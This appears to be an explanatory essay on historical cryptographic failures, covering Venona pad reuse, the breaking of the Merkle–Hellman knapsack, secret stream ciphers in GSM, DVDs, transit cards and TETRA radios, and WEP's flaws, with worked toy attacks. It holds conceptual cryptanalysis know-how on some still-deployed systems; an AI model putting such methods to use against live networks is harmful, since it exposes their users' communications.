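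The KGB learned of the codebreaking from its own agents, including William Weisband, who worked at Arlington Hall, and the British intelligence officer Kim Philby. By then its clerks had used most of the duplicate pages and the Americans already had the telegrams, so changing the pads could protect only new messages.

### What the failure cost

None of this contradicts Shannon's theorem, which covers only a pad that encrypts one message, a condition the factory broke. Venona provides something close to a controlled test of that condition. The translations mark some gaps "unrecovered", where analysts might have succeeded with more text, and others "unrecoverable", where the Soviets had not misused the pad. The same clerks used the same codebook for both kinds of passage, but analysts did not recover the second kind in 37 years of work.

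This condition failed partly because the demand for key grows with traffic, as Shannon's bound implies, and Soviet diplomatic traffic was growing fast from 1942 to 1944. The pad protects against any cryptanalysis, but it requires a factory to produce huge amounts of random digits without taking shortcuts, even with an enemy army approaching. Later schemes with security proofs have also failed because their users did not meet the conditions of the proofs.

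A cipher without the one-time pad's perfect secrecy could have survived this mistake. Rotor machines such as SIGABA routinely encrypted many messages under one key list. If a printer had given two SIGABA networks the same list, the enemy would have had more messages to study under one key, but could not simply have subtracted the key. Modern block ciphers can safely encrypt a great many messages under the same key when used with a fresh initialization vector, a public value that changes with each message. Some methods of using them reveal only whether two messages were identical, even if a vector is repeated.

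But a cipher of that kind is not guaranteed to be secure, and a break can expose everything sent with it. Reusing pad pages endangered only the messages encrypted with those pages. Benson's figures imply that about 30,000 of some 850,000 collected messages, or 3.5 percent, involved reuse, and the codebreakers translated only about a tenth of those. In 1942 the Soviets also had good reason to distrust the alternatives, since the Allies were reading Germany's and Japan's best machine ciphers. Given these numbers, the pad was probably still the right choice, though the 3.5 percent included messages about the atomic bomb.

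The codebook reduced the damage further, although no proof supported its security and the Soviets did not rely on it for secrecy. After the Americans matched the first KGB pages in November 1944, the codebook kept them from reading a message for more than a year. Its older edition protected most of the 1942 and 1943 traffic for nearly a decade.

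## The Merkle–Hellman knapsack: a hard problem used in an easy form

Public-key encryption spares its users the work of printing and delivering secret keys, a burden that contributed to the failure of the Soviet one-time pads. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman of Stanford published one of the first two public-key schemes in 1978; the other was RSA. Theirs seemed to have the stronger theoretical basis because it used the knapsack problem, which theorists count among the hardest of its kind. Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, broke the scheme in 1982.

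### Hiding an easy sum inside a hard one

The problem, called subset sum or the knapsack problem, is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. A list of n numbers has 2^n subsets. Odlyzko, in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*, describes a method faster than checking every subset. It lists the sums each half of the list can make, then looks for one from each half that together equal the total. This still takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10^15 for a hundred numbers.

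Subset sum is also NP-complete, so a fast method that solved every subset-sum problem would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. People have looked for such a method for decades, and most experts doubt that it exists. Diffie (1988), in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, recalls choosing the knapsack from a textbook chapter on NP-complete problems as a possible basis for a cipher. The sender would take a public list of numbers, called weights, and add up the ones whose positions match the 1s in the message.

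But then the receiver has to solve the same hard problem as the eavesdropper. Merkle's solution was to start from a list that makes the problem easy, and disguise it. In a superincreasing list, such as (2, 3, 7, 15), each number is larger than all the earlier ones together. If the total is 24, then 15 must be part of it, because 2, 3 and 7 make only 12. That leaves 9, which must include the 7, and the remaining 2 is the first number. A toy version of the whole scheme runs as follows:

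1. The receiver keeps the weights (2, 3, 7, 15) secret, along with a modulus larger than their sum, 31, and a multiplier, 17.
2. She multiplies each weight by 17 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 31. This gives (3, 20, 26, 7), which she publishes.
3. The sender encrypts 1011 by adding the first, third and fourth public weights, 3 + 26 + 7 = 36.
4. The receiver multiplies 36 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17 because 17 × 11 = 187 leaves a remainder of 1. The result, 396, leaves 24, which is 2 + 7 + 15, so the message was 1011.

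A realistic key had about a hundred weights of 200 bits each, in shuffled order. Odlyzko estimated that the scheme could run more than a hundred times faster than RSA, which explains why people kept trying to repair it.

Experts distrusted knapsacks from the start. In the toy example, the ciphertext, 36, is even, and only the first and fourth public weights are odd, so an eavesdropper knows that the first and fourth bits of the message are equal. Nobody found a way to exploit this leak, but it looked bad. In December 1978, Shamir and Zippel broke a simplified version in *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme*. According to Kolata (1982), in *Knapsack Code Broken*, a report for *Science*, AT&T considered using a knapsack cipher and reportedly dropped the idea on the NSA's advice.

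### Shamir's attack

Multiplying by a secret number does not fully hide the easy list. Write U for the number that undoes the disguise (11 in the example) and M for the modulus. Each public weight a comes from a secret weight b with aU − kM = b, where k is the whole number of times that M goes into aU. Dividing by aM gives

U/M − k/a = b/(aM)

In a realistic key the smallest secret weights are around 2^100, while a and M are around 2^200, so k/a lies within about 2^−300 of U/M. Fractions with denominator a are about 2^−200 apart, so one of them would hardly ever fall that close to U/M by chance. But several of the public weights each have a fraction that close to U/M.

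The attacker guesses which five public weights hide the five smallest secret ones, and can try all 75 million or so choices. For each choice, the attacker looks for whole numbers k that make the five fractions nearly equal. This is integer programming, the search for whole numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities, which is also hard in general. But Hendrik Lenstra had recently found a method that is fast when the number of unknowns is fixed, and here there are only five unknowns. The right values of k give a close approximation to U/M.

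The attacker can decrypt with any U and M that turn the public weights into a superincreasing list, provided the modulus M is larger than that list's sum. Infinitely many pairs meet these conditions, so the attacker doesn't need the receiver's own. In the toy example, multiplying by 13 modulo 37 turns (3, 20, 26, 7) into (2, 1, 5, 17), which is superincreasing once sorted. The ciphertext 36 becomes 24 again, by coincidence, and 24 = 2 + 5 + 17, which gives 1011.

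Jeffrey Lagarias of Bell Laboratories later proved that a version of the attack runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time it takes grows only as a fixed power of the key length. He also proved that the share of keys it misses shrinks toward zero as keys get longer. The cipher never had a proof of security. Longer keys would not have made the scheme secure, since they slow the receiver down about as much as the attacker.

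Hellman told Kolata that he and his colleagues had tried similar approaches and failed, and that Shamir knew more about integer programming. So they had failed to break their own cipher partly because of which mathematics they happened to know.

### Merkle's two prizes

In 1976 Merkle had sent out flyers offering $100 to anyone who broke the scheme. Shamir kept one, mailed it back with a seven-page summary of his attack, and got his check.

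The first reaction was to repair the design. Diffie recounts that Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician who studied such systems, thought he could avoid the attack by choosing the multiplier and modulus more carefully. Simmons soon learned that the attack extended to a much larger class of knapsacks. At Crypto '82, Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, set an Apple II to work on a challenge, and at the end of the session its answer matched the one in a sealed envelope. Diffie, who chaired the session, advised against trusting knapsacks with anything valuable without "a much deeper theory of their functioning than was currently available".

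Merkle then offered $1,000 for a break of the iterated version, which disguises the list several times, each time with a new multiplier and modulus. Schlafly (1995), in *Legal argument invalidates Merkle-Hellman*, a court filing against the holders of the patent, notes that Merkle recommended two or three rounds. Ernest Brickell won the prize in 1984 by breaking a system with forty rounds and a hundred weights in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer. The extra rounds had not removed the telltale fractions left by the easy list.

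Schlafly also states that the companies selling the patented technology never put the knapsack in their products. He was suing them, but if he is right, the knapsack's failure did little harm compared with Enigma's. The designers published the method and offered a prize for breaking it, and the prize was won before much depended on the cipher.

### An attack that ignores the disguise

Brickell, and separately Lagarias and Odlyzko, also found attacks that do not depend on how the receiver made the weights. These attacks work when the density, which is the number of weights divided by their size in bits, is low. For example, a hundred weights of 200 bits have a density of 0.5.

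The Lagarias–Odlyzko attack uses a lattice, the set of all points reachable by adding and subtracting whole multiples of some starting vectors. For the toy ciphertext, the attacker starts with

- (1, 0, 0, 0, −3)
- (0, 1, 0, 0, −20)
- (0, 0, 1, 0, −26)
- (0, 0, 0, 1, −7)
- (0, 0, 0, 0, 36)

Adding the first, third, fourth and fifth vectors gives (1, 0, 1, 1, 0). The first four entries are the message, and the last is zero because the chosen weights add up to the ciphertext. This vector is very short because it contains only zeros and ones, and no other nonzero vector in this lattice is as short except its negative. An attacker can therefore read the message by finding the shortest nonzero vector.

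Lattice reduction is a way to do that search. It repeatedly subtracts multiples of one vector from another and reorders them, replacing the starting vectors with shorter ones that generate the same lattice. László Lovász found a fast method, which he published with Arjen Lenstra and Hendrik Lenstra in 1982. It guarantees only a vector that is not too much longer than the shortest, but in practice it does far better, and in low dimensions it usually finds the shortest one.

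If an attacker could always find shortest vectors, the method would solve almost all random knapsacks with a density below 0.6463. LaMacchia (1993) reports that he and his co-authors raised the threshold to 0.9408, and that Joux and Stern reached essentially the same figure at about the same time. Above a density of 1, two messages can have the same ciphertext, so designers had only a narrow range of densities left. Iterating the modular multiplication lowered the density further, because each modulus has to exceed the sum of the previous weights. With a hundred weights, each round adds about six bits to their size, and forty rounds would bring the density down from 0.5 to about a quarter.

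### What NP-completeness did not promise

NP-completeness describes the worst case. It implies that no fast method solves every subset-sum problem, unless every problem in NP is easy. A fast method could still solve nearly all of them, and Odlyzko points out that many NP-complete problems are easy on average.

Merkle–Hellman public keys were a tiny fraction of all possible knapsacks. By a rough count, there are 2^20,000 possible lists of a hundred 200-bit weights, and the method can produce about 2^16,000 of them, or one in 2^4,000. Every list it produces has an easy list inside it. Even a proof that knapsacks are hard on average would not have covered these keys.

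In 1979 Gilles Brassard proved, roughly, that breaking a cipher of this kind cannot be as hard as the hardest problems in NP unless NP equals co-NP, the class of problems in which "no" answers are quick to check. That equality would be a great surprise. A ciphertext has only one plaintext, so revealing the plaintext proves whether its first bit is a 1, but nobody knows a short way to prove a "no" answer to an NP-complete problem. Breaking the knapsack cipher was therefore probably easier than solving subset sums in general, though Brassard's result did not show how much easier.

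A security proof in the style of Goldwasser and Micali would have exposed the gap. Writing one would have required stating the assumption that disguised knapsacks are hard to solve, and would have made it clear that NP-completeness does not imply it. The assumption could still have been false, but readers would have known it was unproven.

### Ajtai's repair

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai of IBM found a problem whose random instances do have a worst-case guarantee. It resembles a knapsack in which each weight is a column of n numbers. The task is to take many random columns and find small whole-number multiples of them, not all zero, that add up to zero modulo q in every row. Ajtai proved that anyone who can do this for a noticeable share of random columns can also find fairly short vectors in every lattice of dimension n.

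His reduction starts from any lattice for which only long vectors are known. It picks many random points near lattice points, randomly displaced by enough to hide the lattice's structure, and records their positions on a fine grid as columns of numbers modulo q. These columns look random, so the solver works on them. Combining the points using the multiples that the solver returns cancels the large parts, and what remains yields a lattice vector shorter than the starting ones. Repeating this gives shorter and shorter vectors. So if short vectors are hard to find in even some lattices, the problem is also hard for random columns, and a designer who draws keys at random will almost never get an easy one.

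Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork turned this kind of guarantee into public-key encryption in 1997, and Oded Regev published a simpler scheme in 2005. In Regev's scheme, the public key is a list of random equations modulo q whose right-hand sides each contain a small error. The sender adds up a random subset of the equations and, to send a 1, also adds about q/2 to the right-hand side of the total. The receiver knows the solution, so she can see whether the total is off by a little or by about q/2. The sender is again computing a subset sum, but this time the public list was not made from an easy one. ML-KEM, the American key-exchange standard meant to resist quantum computers, descends from Regev's scheme and uses lattices with extra structure to save space. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic's 2026 results lowered confidence in such lattices but did not lead the NSA to change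 its advice on the standard.

Ajtai's theorem replaced one unproven assumption with a better one. Finding fairly short lattice vectors is probably not NP-complete, and the evidence that it is hard is again that people have tried and failed. In the 1980s Odlyzko thought it prudent for designers of knapsack ciphers to assume that attackers could find shortest vectors efficiently. Modern lattice encryption assumes that they can't in lattices with hundreds of dimensions or more.

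### The comparison with RSA

RSA dates from the same few years and had even less theory to support its hardness. Nobody has proved that breaking it is as hard as factoring, as Diffie noted in 1988, and factoring is probably not NP-complete. In 1978, someone choosing between the two ciphers by the reputation of the underlying problem would have picked the knapsack.

Unlike a Merkle–Hellman key, an RSA key contains no disguised easy problem. The public number is the product of two large random primes, the kind of number that is hardest to factor with known methods, and the secret is the two primes. Designers were therefore relying on the hardness of the same kind of instances that people had been trying to solve.

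RSA has also become weaker, but slowly enough for longer keys to make up for it. Its inventors' first challenge used a number of about 430 bits, and Odlyzko recalls that people long considered 500 bits quite secure. According to Cook's *New RSA number factored*, Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number in September 2026, and an 896-bit number was factored 16 days later. SciTechDaily notes that current practice calls for at least 2,048 bits. Using a larger number still slows factoring much more than it slows RSA itself, whereas larger knapsack keys never gave that advantage against Shamir's attack.

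As of early December 2026, nobody has published a practical attack on properly padded RSA of that size using ordinary computers. The date matters because Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed a new discovery on 3 December but declined to name the algorithms. The NSA's guidance that week still suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which would be strange advice if the agency knew of a practical break at that size. Quantum computers are a separate threat. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a machine with fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, the basic units of quantum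 hardware, could factor a 2,048-bit key.

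## Secret proprietary ciphers in phones, DVDs, transit cards and police radios

Merkle and Hellman published their cipher and paid the people who broke it. The ciphers that went into mobile phones, DVDs, transit cards and police radios in the 1990s were secret, and outsiders could study them only after someone took a device apart or leaked the design. Attackers then broke all six ciphers in this table.

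| Cipher | Product and date | Key length | Work to break it | Public break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 | GSM phones, 1991 | 64 bits, 54 effective | minutes on a PC, after long preparation | 2000 |
| A5/2 | GSM phones, early 1990s | 64 bits, 54 effective | about 2^16 steps | 1999 |
| CSS | DVDs, 1996 | 40 bits | about 2^16 steps | 1999 |
| Crypto-1 | Mifare Classic cards, 1994 | 48 bits | under a second | 2008 |
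| GEA-1 | GPRS mobile data, 1998 | 64 bits | about 2^40 steps | 2011 |
| TEA1 | TETRA radios, 1995 | 80 bits | about 2^32 steps | 2023 |

### Shift registers and linear equations

All six are stream ciphers built from shift registers. A linear feedback shift register is a row of bits. At each step the bits move along one place, the last bit is output, and the XOR of certain bits fills the empty first place. This takes very little hardware, and with well-chosen feedback positions an n-bit register passes through 2^n − 1 states before it repeats.

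Consider a register with four secret bits, a, b, c and d. It outputs the leftmost bit and fills the gap on the right with the XOR of the first two. Its output is a, b, c, d, then a⊕b, b⊕c, c⊕d, a⊕b⊕d and so on, where ⊕ means XOR. Suppose an eavesdropper knows part of a message and so recovers the fifth to eighth bits of the keystream, which are 1, 0, 1, 0. That gives four equations:

- a ⊕ b = 1
- b ⊕ c = 0
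- c ⊕ d = 1
- a ⊕ b ⊕ d = 0

XORing the first equation with the last gives d = 1. The third equation then gives c = 0, the second b = 0 and the first a = 1. The eavesdropper has recovered the whole key, 1001, without guessing any of it.

This works at any length because every output bit, however late, is the XOR of some of the starting bits. A 64-bit register has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible keys, but solving 64 equations for 64 unknowns takes only about 64³, or 260,000, single-bit operations. Cryptographers have known since the 1960s that a shift register on its own is useless as a cipher.

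Designers therefore make the cipher nonlinear, for example by stepping the registers irregularly or by passing several bits through a filter that multiplies some of them together. Given enough keystream, an attacker can still treat each distinct product, such as ab, as a new unknown and solve the equations as before. So the filter has to produce more distinct products than the number of equations the attacker can collect.

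### GSM's two ciphers

The European group that wrote the standard for GSM, the second generation of mobile phones, specified the ciphers A5/1 and A5/2. *Eavesdropping on GSM* (2011) describes A5/1 as the main cipher in most Western countries and A5/2 as by far the weakest in the standard. According to *Securing Speech in GSM Networks using DES with Random Permutation and Inversion* (2012), Marc Briceno and colleagues extracted both ciphers from a handset in the late 1990s, and attacks soon followed.

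A5/1 has three registers, and a majority vote among three of their bits decides which ones move at each step. An eavesdropper who doesn't know which registers moved can't write down the equations linking the keystream to their contents. But the registers hold only 64 bits in total, so an attacker can compute in advance the keystream for a large sample of their possible states. The registers pass through so many states during a short stretch of conversation that one of them is probably in the sample. Alex Biryukov and colleagues needed about two seconds of keystream and a few minutes on a PC to break the cipher this way.

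In A5/2, a fourth register controls the stepping of the other three. It has only 2^16 possible starting states, so an attacker can try them all. Each guess determines when the other registers step, and the remaining equations contain products of at most two bits. There are few enough of these products to replace each with a new unknown, which makes the equations linear.

In 2003 Barkan, Biham and Keller showed in *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* how to recover an A5/2 key without knowing any of the conversation. GSM phones add error-correcting bits to speech before they encrypt it, and these bits have fixed linear relations to the rest. XORing the right ciphertext bits cancels the speech and leaves equations that involve only the key. The attack needed a few dozen milliseconds of a call and found the key in under a second. It also threatened networks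 that used better ciphers, because a phone used the same key for every cipher and a false base station could make it switch to A5/2.

*A5/1 is in the Air* (2025) notes that GSM still connects older phones, smart meters and trackers, that the move to newer ciphers is gradual, and that attackers can force modern phones to fall back to GSM.

### DVDs and transit cards

Matsushita and Toshiba designed the Content Scramble System (CSS) to stop people copying films on DVD. Its licensing body refused to license players for Linux, whose developers publish their source code. In October 1999 a program called DeCSS appeared that could decrypt the discs. *Cryptography in Home Entertainment* says that most people credit it to Jon Johansen, who was 15. Somebody also posted the cipher's source code anonymously.

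Within days, Stevenson (1999) reported in *More on CSS* that he could recover a 40-bit key with 2^16 work from six known bytes of keystream. CSS adds the outputs of two registers, and the key supplies 16 bits of one and 24 bits of the other. The attacker guesses the 16 bits, computes the shorter register's output, and subtracts it from the known keystream. This leaves the longer register's output, and solving linear equations gives its 24 bits. The attack takes at most 65,536 guesses, compared with about a trillion for trying every key.

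A strong cipher would not have saved CSS, the DVD encryption scheme, as Schneier argued in *DVD Encryption Broken* (1999). Every player has to contain a key to show the film, so the people CSS was meant to keep out already had keys inside their own players. Nobody could change the discs already sold, and DVD players still use CSS.

Crypto-1 protected the Mifare Classic, a contactless card that Philips (whose chip business is now NXP) sold by the billion. Sanfèlix's *Crypto Series* (2009) lists London's Oyster card and the Dutch OV-chipkaart among its uses. Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz recovered the cipher by slicing the chip into layers and photographing its circuits under a microscope. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (2008) recounts how a group at Radboud University in the Netherlands recovered it by studying how cards and readers responded to each other.

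The cipher in the Mifare Classic card has one 48-bit register and a filter that reads 20 of its bits, all in every second position. Each output bit therefore depends on only half the register, and the next one depends on the other half. An attacker can work out the two halves almost separately, with about 2^24 possibilities for each. By 2009 the best attack took under a second, according to *Wirelessly Pickpocketing a Mifare Classic Card* by Garcia, van Rossum and colleagues.

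NXP released hardened cards that still used Crypto-1, and researchers broke them in 2015. NXP now advises customers to move to other products. HID, a competitor, had offered its iClass card as a replacement and also kept the card's security mechanisms secret, but *Wirelessly Lockpicking a Smart Card Reader* (2014) broke them too.

### GEA-1 and the missing 24 bits

GPRS brought the internet to GSM phones. A group of cryptographers at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) produced its first cipher, GEA-1, in 1998. Six organizations spent 429 working days on it. Nohl and Luca Melette reverse-engineered the cipher and broke it on stage in 2011, but gave few details. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues got the design from an anonymous source and published the first analysis, *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, in 2021.

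GEA-1 scrambles the key into a 64-bit seed and uses the seed to fill three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits. The first and third registers hold 64 bits between them, but the seed can put them into only 2^40 joint states, instead of the expected number of nearly 2^64, because 24 bits' worth of changes to the seed leave both registers unchanged.

The attacker first makes a table of the second register's output from each of its 2^32 states. For each new key, the attacker runs through the 2^40 joint states of the other two registers, XORs their output with known keystream to find what the second register would have had to output, and looks that up in the table. The search took 25 minutes on a cluster of four 64-core processors and needed 65 bits of known keystream, which an eavesdropper can get from predictable packet headers.

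To test whether the 24-bit loss could be an accident, Beierle and colleagues chose the feedback positions of the two registers at random a million times. The loss was never more than nine bits, and each additional bit made a loss about four times rarer. If that pattern continued, a loss of 24 bits would turn up about once in 10^14 tries. Under the design requirements, the cipher had to be "generally exportable", and a French decree of 1998 relaxed the controls on ciphers that an attacker could search in 2^40 trials. The designers were evidently competent, since the filter follows sound principles and the analysts found no weakness in it.

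The successor, GEA-2, came about a year later, after export rules had eased, and doesn't have this flaw. The best attack on it takes about 2^45 steps and needs 1,600 bytes of known keystream.

ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but all six models from 2016 to 2018 that Beierle and colleagues tested still supported it. By then, none of the 100 operators in a survey used it. Supporting it was still dangerous, because an attacker with a false base station could make a phone reuse an old session key with GEA-1 and so recover traffic that a better cipher had protected.

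### TETRA

TETRA is a radio standard for police, emergency services, armed forces and operators of infrastructure such as railways and power grids. ETSI published most of it in 1995 but showed the ciphers only to manufacturers and others who signed non-disclosure agreements, which also required products to resist reverse engineering. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, extracted three of the four ciphers from a Motorola radio by exploiting bugs in its software and measuring small differences in how long its chip took to decrypt.

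TEA1, the cipher for general commercial use, takes an 80-bit key and immediately compresses it into a 32-bit register. The key affects the keystream only through this register, so 2^48 different keys produce the same keystream. One graphics card tried all 2^32 register values in 52 seconds.

In Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, explained why the cipher's strength was reduced from 80 bits to 32. He said that at 80 bits it "wouldn't be exportable". He declined to call the reduction a backdoor and thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue, the researchers' firm, responded in *TETRA:BURST* by running the attack on a laptop from 1998. A developer told Crypto Museum that the reduction was plainly visible in the specification, but customers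 could not see that document. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) points to a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006 that described exported TETRA encryption as "less than 40-bits", so at least one government knew about the reduction.

Meijer and colleagues also found flaws that export rules didn't cause. TETRA radios use the network's time as the initialization vector, and base stations broadcast the time without authenticating it. An attacker who imitates a base station can set a radio's clock back and make it reuse a keystream, the same mistake that exposed the Soviet pads. This attack works whichever cipher the network uses. Another flaw lets a false base station force an all-zero session key if it can predict the radio's random number. A third flaw lets an attacker identify radios after about 2^40 steps, or 16 seconds on a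 graphics card.

ETSI amended the standard and produced three replacement ciphers. At first it kept these secret too, on what Murgatroyd called a "strong recommendation" from governments. In November 2023 it agreed to publish the old and new algorithms. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* draws parallels between TEA1's key reduction and TEA7, one of the replacements.

The researchers had advised TEA1 users to add end-to-end encryption, a second layer that only the two radios can remove. In August 2025 they reported on a version of that layer extracted from a Sepura radio. It used AES, a public cipher that nobody has broken, but one variant cut the 128-bit key to 56 bits. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) lists two further problems: an attacker without the key could inject voice traffic, and the fix for the clock attack was insufficient. ETSI replied that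 a group in an industry association, not ETSI, had produced the end-to-end design. A 56-bit key has about 17 million times as many possibilities as a 32-bit key, so at the speed of the TEA1 search, one graphics card would need about 28 years and a thousand would need about ten days. heise online's *Digital public authority radio* lists intelligence services and special forces among the users, and their opponents can afford a thousand cards.

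### What caused each failure

All six ciphers lacked a proof of security, but they failed for quite different reasons, and not all of the failures came from designing by intuition.

GEA-1 and TEA1 were deliberately weakened, and the same is probably true of A5/2, which Midnight Blue also lists among ciphers weakened for export. A definition of security would not have helped, since the designers had to produce something breakable. TEA2, the cipher for European emergency services, has nearly the same structure as TEA1 and was just as secret, but its key register holds all 80 bits of the key, and Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in it. Any count of failed ad hoc ciphers has to treat deliberately weakened ones separately.

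CSS and A5/1 were weak partly because their keys were short. Schneier saw no reason for CSS to use 40-bit keys, since intelligence agencies had no need to decrypt films, but export rules at the time commonly limited keys to 40 bits. The same rules led to the "export-grade" keys in early web browsers. A determined hobbyist could have broken even a perfect 40-bit cipher, but flaws in CSS's design reduced the work to 65,536 guesses.

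CSS is the clearest case of ignorance of theory. In 1985, eleven years before the first DVDs, Thomas Siegenthaler had published methods that attack a cipher's registers one at a time. A5/1's designers have a better excuse, because the general attack on stream ciphers with small internal states was not published until the mid-1990s, when GSM phones were already on sale.

Crypto-1 had to fit on a very cheap card that draws its power from the reader. These limits may explain the 48-bit key and the single register, but not why the filter takes its inputs from every second position, since less regular positions would have needed almost no extra circuitry.

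Secrecy kept the flaws in these ciphers from people who would have reported them. It did not cause the flaws, and TEA2 shows that a secret cipher can be sound. Crypto-1 lasted 14 years and TEA1 lasted 28, while CSS lasted only days after its source code came out. RC4, another stream cipher that began as a trade secret, held up well enough after a leak in 1994 that engineers chose it for the first Wi-Fi encryption.

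Publication doesn't guarantee review either. TETRA's clock flaw was in the public part of the standard, and anyone could have found it without knowing the ciphers. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secrecy around the rest of the standard discouraged people from looking, and proprietary equipment made an attack hard to test. Murgatroyd told Zetter that he knew of no attacks on TETRA, but he agreed when she replied that an intelligence agency would not tell him about one.

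## WEP: how the first Wi-Fi encryption failed

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) was the encryption in the first Wi-Fi standard, released in 1997. Unlike the TETRA ciphers, WEP was public, although a copy of the standard cost hundreds of dollars. Its cipher, RC4, had a good reputation. In 2000 and 2001 researchers found three separate flaws in WEP, each enough to defeat it, and only one involved a weakness in RC4.

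A computer encrypts a packet with WEP in four steps:

1. It computes a 32-bit checksum of the message, called a CRC-32, and appends it.
2. It picks a 24-bit initialization vector (IV) and puts it in front of the network's secret key. The two together are the RC4 key for this packet.
3. RC4 stretches that key into a keystream, and the computer XORs the message and checksum with it.
4. The computer transmits the IV unencrypted, followed by the ciphertext.

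Each packet needs its own keystream because radio links lose packets, and a receiver that missed one would lose its place in a continuous stream. The secret key had 40 bits because of American export rules. Manufacturers soon offered 104 bits and sold this as "128-bit" encryption by counting the IV as part of the key. Most networks used the same secret key for everybody, and people rarely changed it because that meant reconfiguring every computer.

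*Intercepting Mobile Communications*, by Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, quotes the standard's claim that WEP's security "relies on the difficulty of discovering the secret key through a brute-force attack". This claim resembles the first faulty definition Katz and Lindell hear from students, that a cipher is secure if nobody can find the key. Attackers could read and forge WEP traffic without finding the key.

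### Repeated IVs

A 24-bit IV allows 2^24, or about 16.8 million, keystreams for each secret key. When two packets have the same IV, XORing their ciphertexts cancels the keystream, just as subtraction cancelled the reused Soviet pads. If computers choose IVs at random, the chance that n packets all have different IVs is about e^(−n²/2^25). The chance falls below one half at about 4,800 packets, which a busy network sends within minutes.

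Counting IVs up from zero delays the first repeat, but an access point (the radio base station of a Wi-Fi network) sending 1,500-byte packets at five megabits a second still runs out of IVs in about 11 hours. The cards that Borisov and his co-authors tested also reset the IV to zero whenever someone plugged them into a laptop, so low-numbered IVs repeated often. The standard recommended changing the IV with every packet but did not require it.

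An attacker who knew the contents of one encrypted packet could recover its keystream. One way to know the contents was to email the victim and wait for them to read the message over Wi-Fi. WEP's optional login procedure made this easier. The access point sent a random 128-byte challenge unencrypted, and the laptop proved that it had the key by sending the challenge back encrypted. An eavesdropper could XOR the two messages to get the keystream and use it to answer every later challenge, because receivers had to accept old IVs. Given enough time, an attacker could build a table of the keystreams for all the IVs, which would take up about 24 gigabytes regardless of the secret key's length.

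### A checksum the attacker can correct

CRC-32 catches random transmission errors well, but it is linear, meaning that for messages of equal length, the checksum of x ⊕ y is the checksum of x XORed with the checksum of y. (The usual version also XORs in a constant, which an attacker can allow for.) XORing with a keystream preserves this relation, so an attacker who can't read a packet can still change it and correct its checksum.

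A toy checksum that XORs the two halves of a four-bit message has the same property. The message 1011 has the checksum 10 ⊕ 11 = 01, so the sender encrypts 101101. With the keystream 011010, the ciphertext is 110111. An attacker who wants to flip the first bit of the message computes the checksum of 1000, which is 10, and XORs 100010 into the ciphertext to get 010101. The receiver decrypts this to 001111, which is the message 0011 with the checksum 11. The checksum is correct, even though the attacker knew neither the message nor the keystream.

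Borisov and colleagues used this to make the access point decrypt packets for them. Suppose a laptop sends a packet to a website. The attacker usually knows or can guess the destination address, so they can change it to the address of a machine they control. The access point decrypts the packet, as it does all traffic to the internet, and forwards it to the attacker's machine.

They also found a slower method that needs no internet connection. Internet traffic has its own checksum, and a computer acknowledges a packet only if that checksum is right. If the attacker flips two bits 16 places apart, the checksum stays right exactly when the two original bits were different. The attacker can recognize the acknowledgement by its length, so each attempt reveals whether two bits of the encrypted message were equal. Cryptographers call a receiver used this way an oracle.

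A message authentication code would have prevented these forgeries, because its tag depends on a key. Borisov and his co-authors cite warnings going back to 1985 about using CRCs for this purpose.

### How RC4 gave away the key

Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, designed RC4 in 1987. Someone leaked its secret design in September 1994. In *RC4 Algorithm revealed*, a post to several internet newsgroups, Sterndark (1994) claimed to be "shocked" at the disclosure.

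RC4 keeps a list S of the numbers 0 to 255 in scrambled order. The list has so many possible orders that in 2001 the best attack on RC4's keystream generator needed more than 2^700 steps. In *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4*, Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir (2001) instead attacked the part that scrambles the list at the start.

The list begins in order, with S[0] = 0, S[1] = 1 and so on, and a pointer j begins at 0. A second pointer, i, then goes through the list from 0 to 255. At each step RC4 adds S[i] and the next byte of the key to j, dropping multiples of 256, and swaps S[i] with S[j]. Suppose a packet's IV is (3, 255, 10) and the first secret byte, which the attacker wants to find, is 100:

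- At i = 0, j becomes 0 + 0 + 3 = 3. The swap gives S[0] = 3 and S[3] = 0.
- At i = 1, j becomes 3 + 1 + 255 = 259, which is 3 again. The swap gives S[1] = 0 and S[3] = 1.
- At i = 2, j becomes 3 + 2 + 10 = 15. The swap gives S[2] = 15 and S[15] = 2.
- At i = 3, j becomes 15 + 1 + 100 = 116. The swap gives S[3] = 116.

The IV is public, so the attacker can carry out the first three steps too. The attacker then knows that the fourth step adds 16 to the secret byte, and that the number at the resulting position moves into S[3].

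To produce the first byte of keystream, RC4 sets i to 1 and j to S[1], swaps S[i] with S[j], and outputs the number at position S[i] + S[j]. If the other 252 steps haven't changed S[0], S[1] or S[3], then j is 0, the swap gives S[1] = 3 and S[0] = 0, and the output is S[3], or 116. Subtracting 16 gives the secret byte, 100. The attacker can work out this output because nearly every Wi-Fi packet begins with the same known byte.

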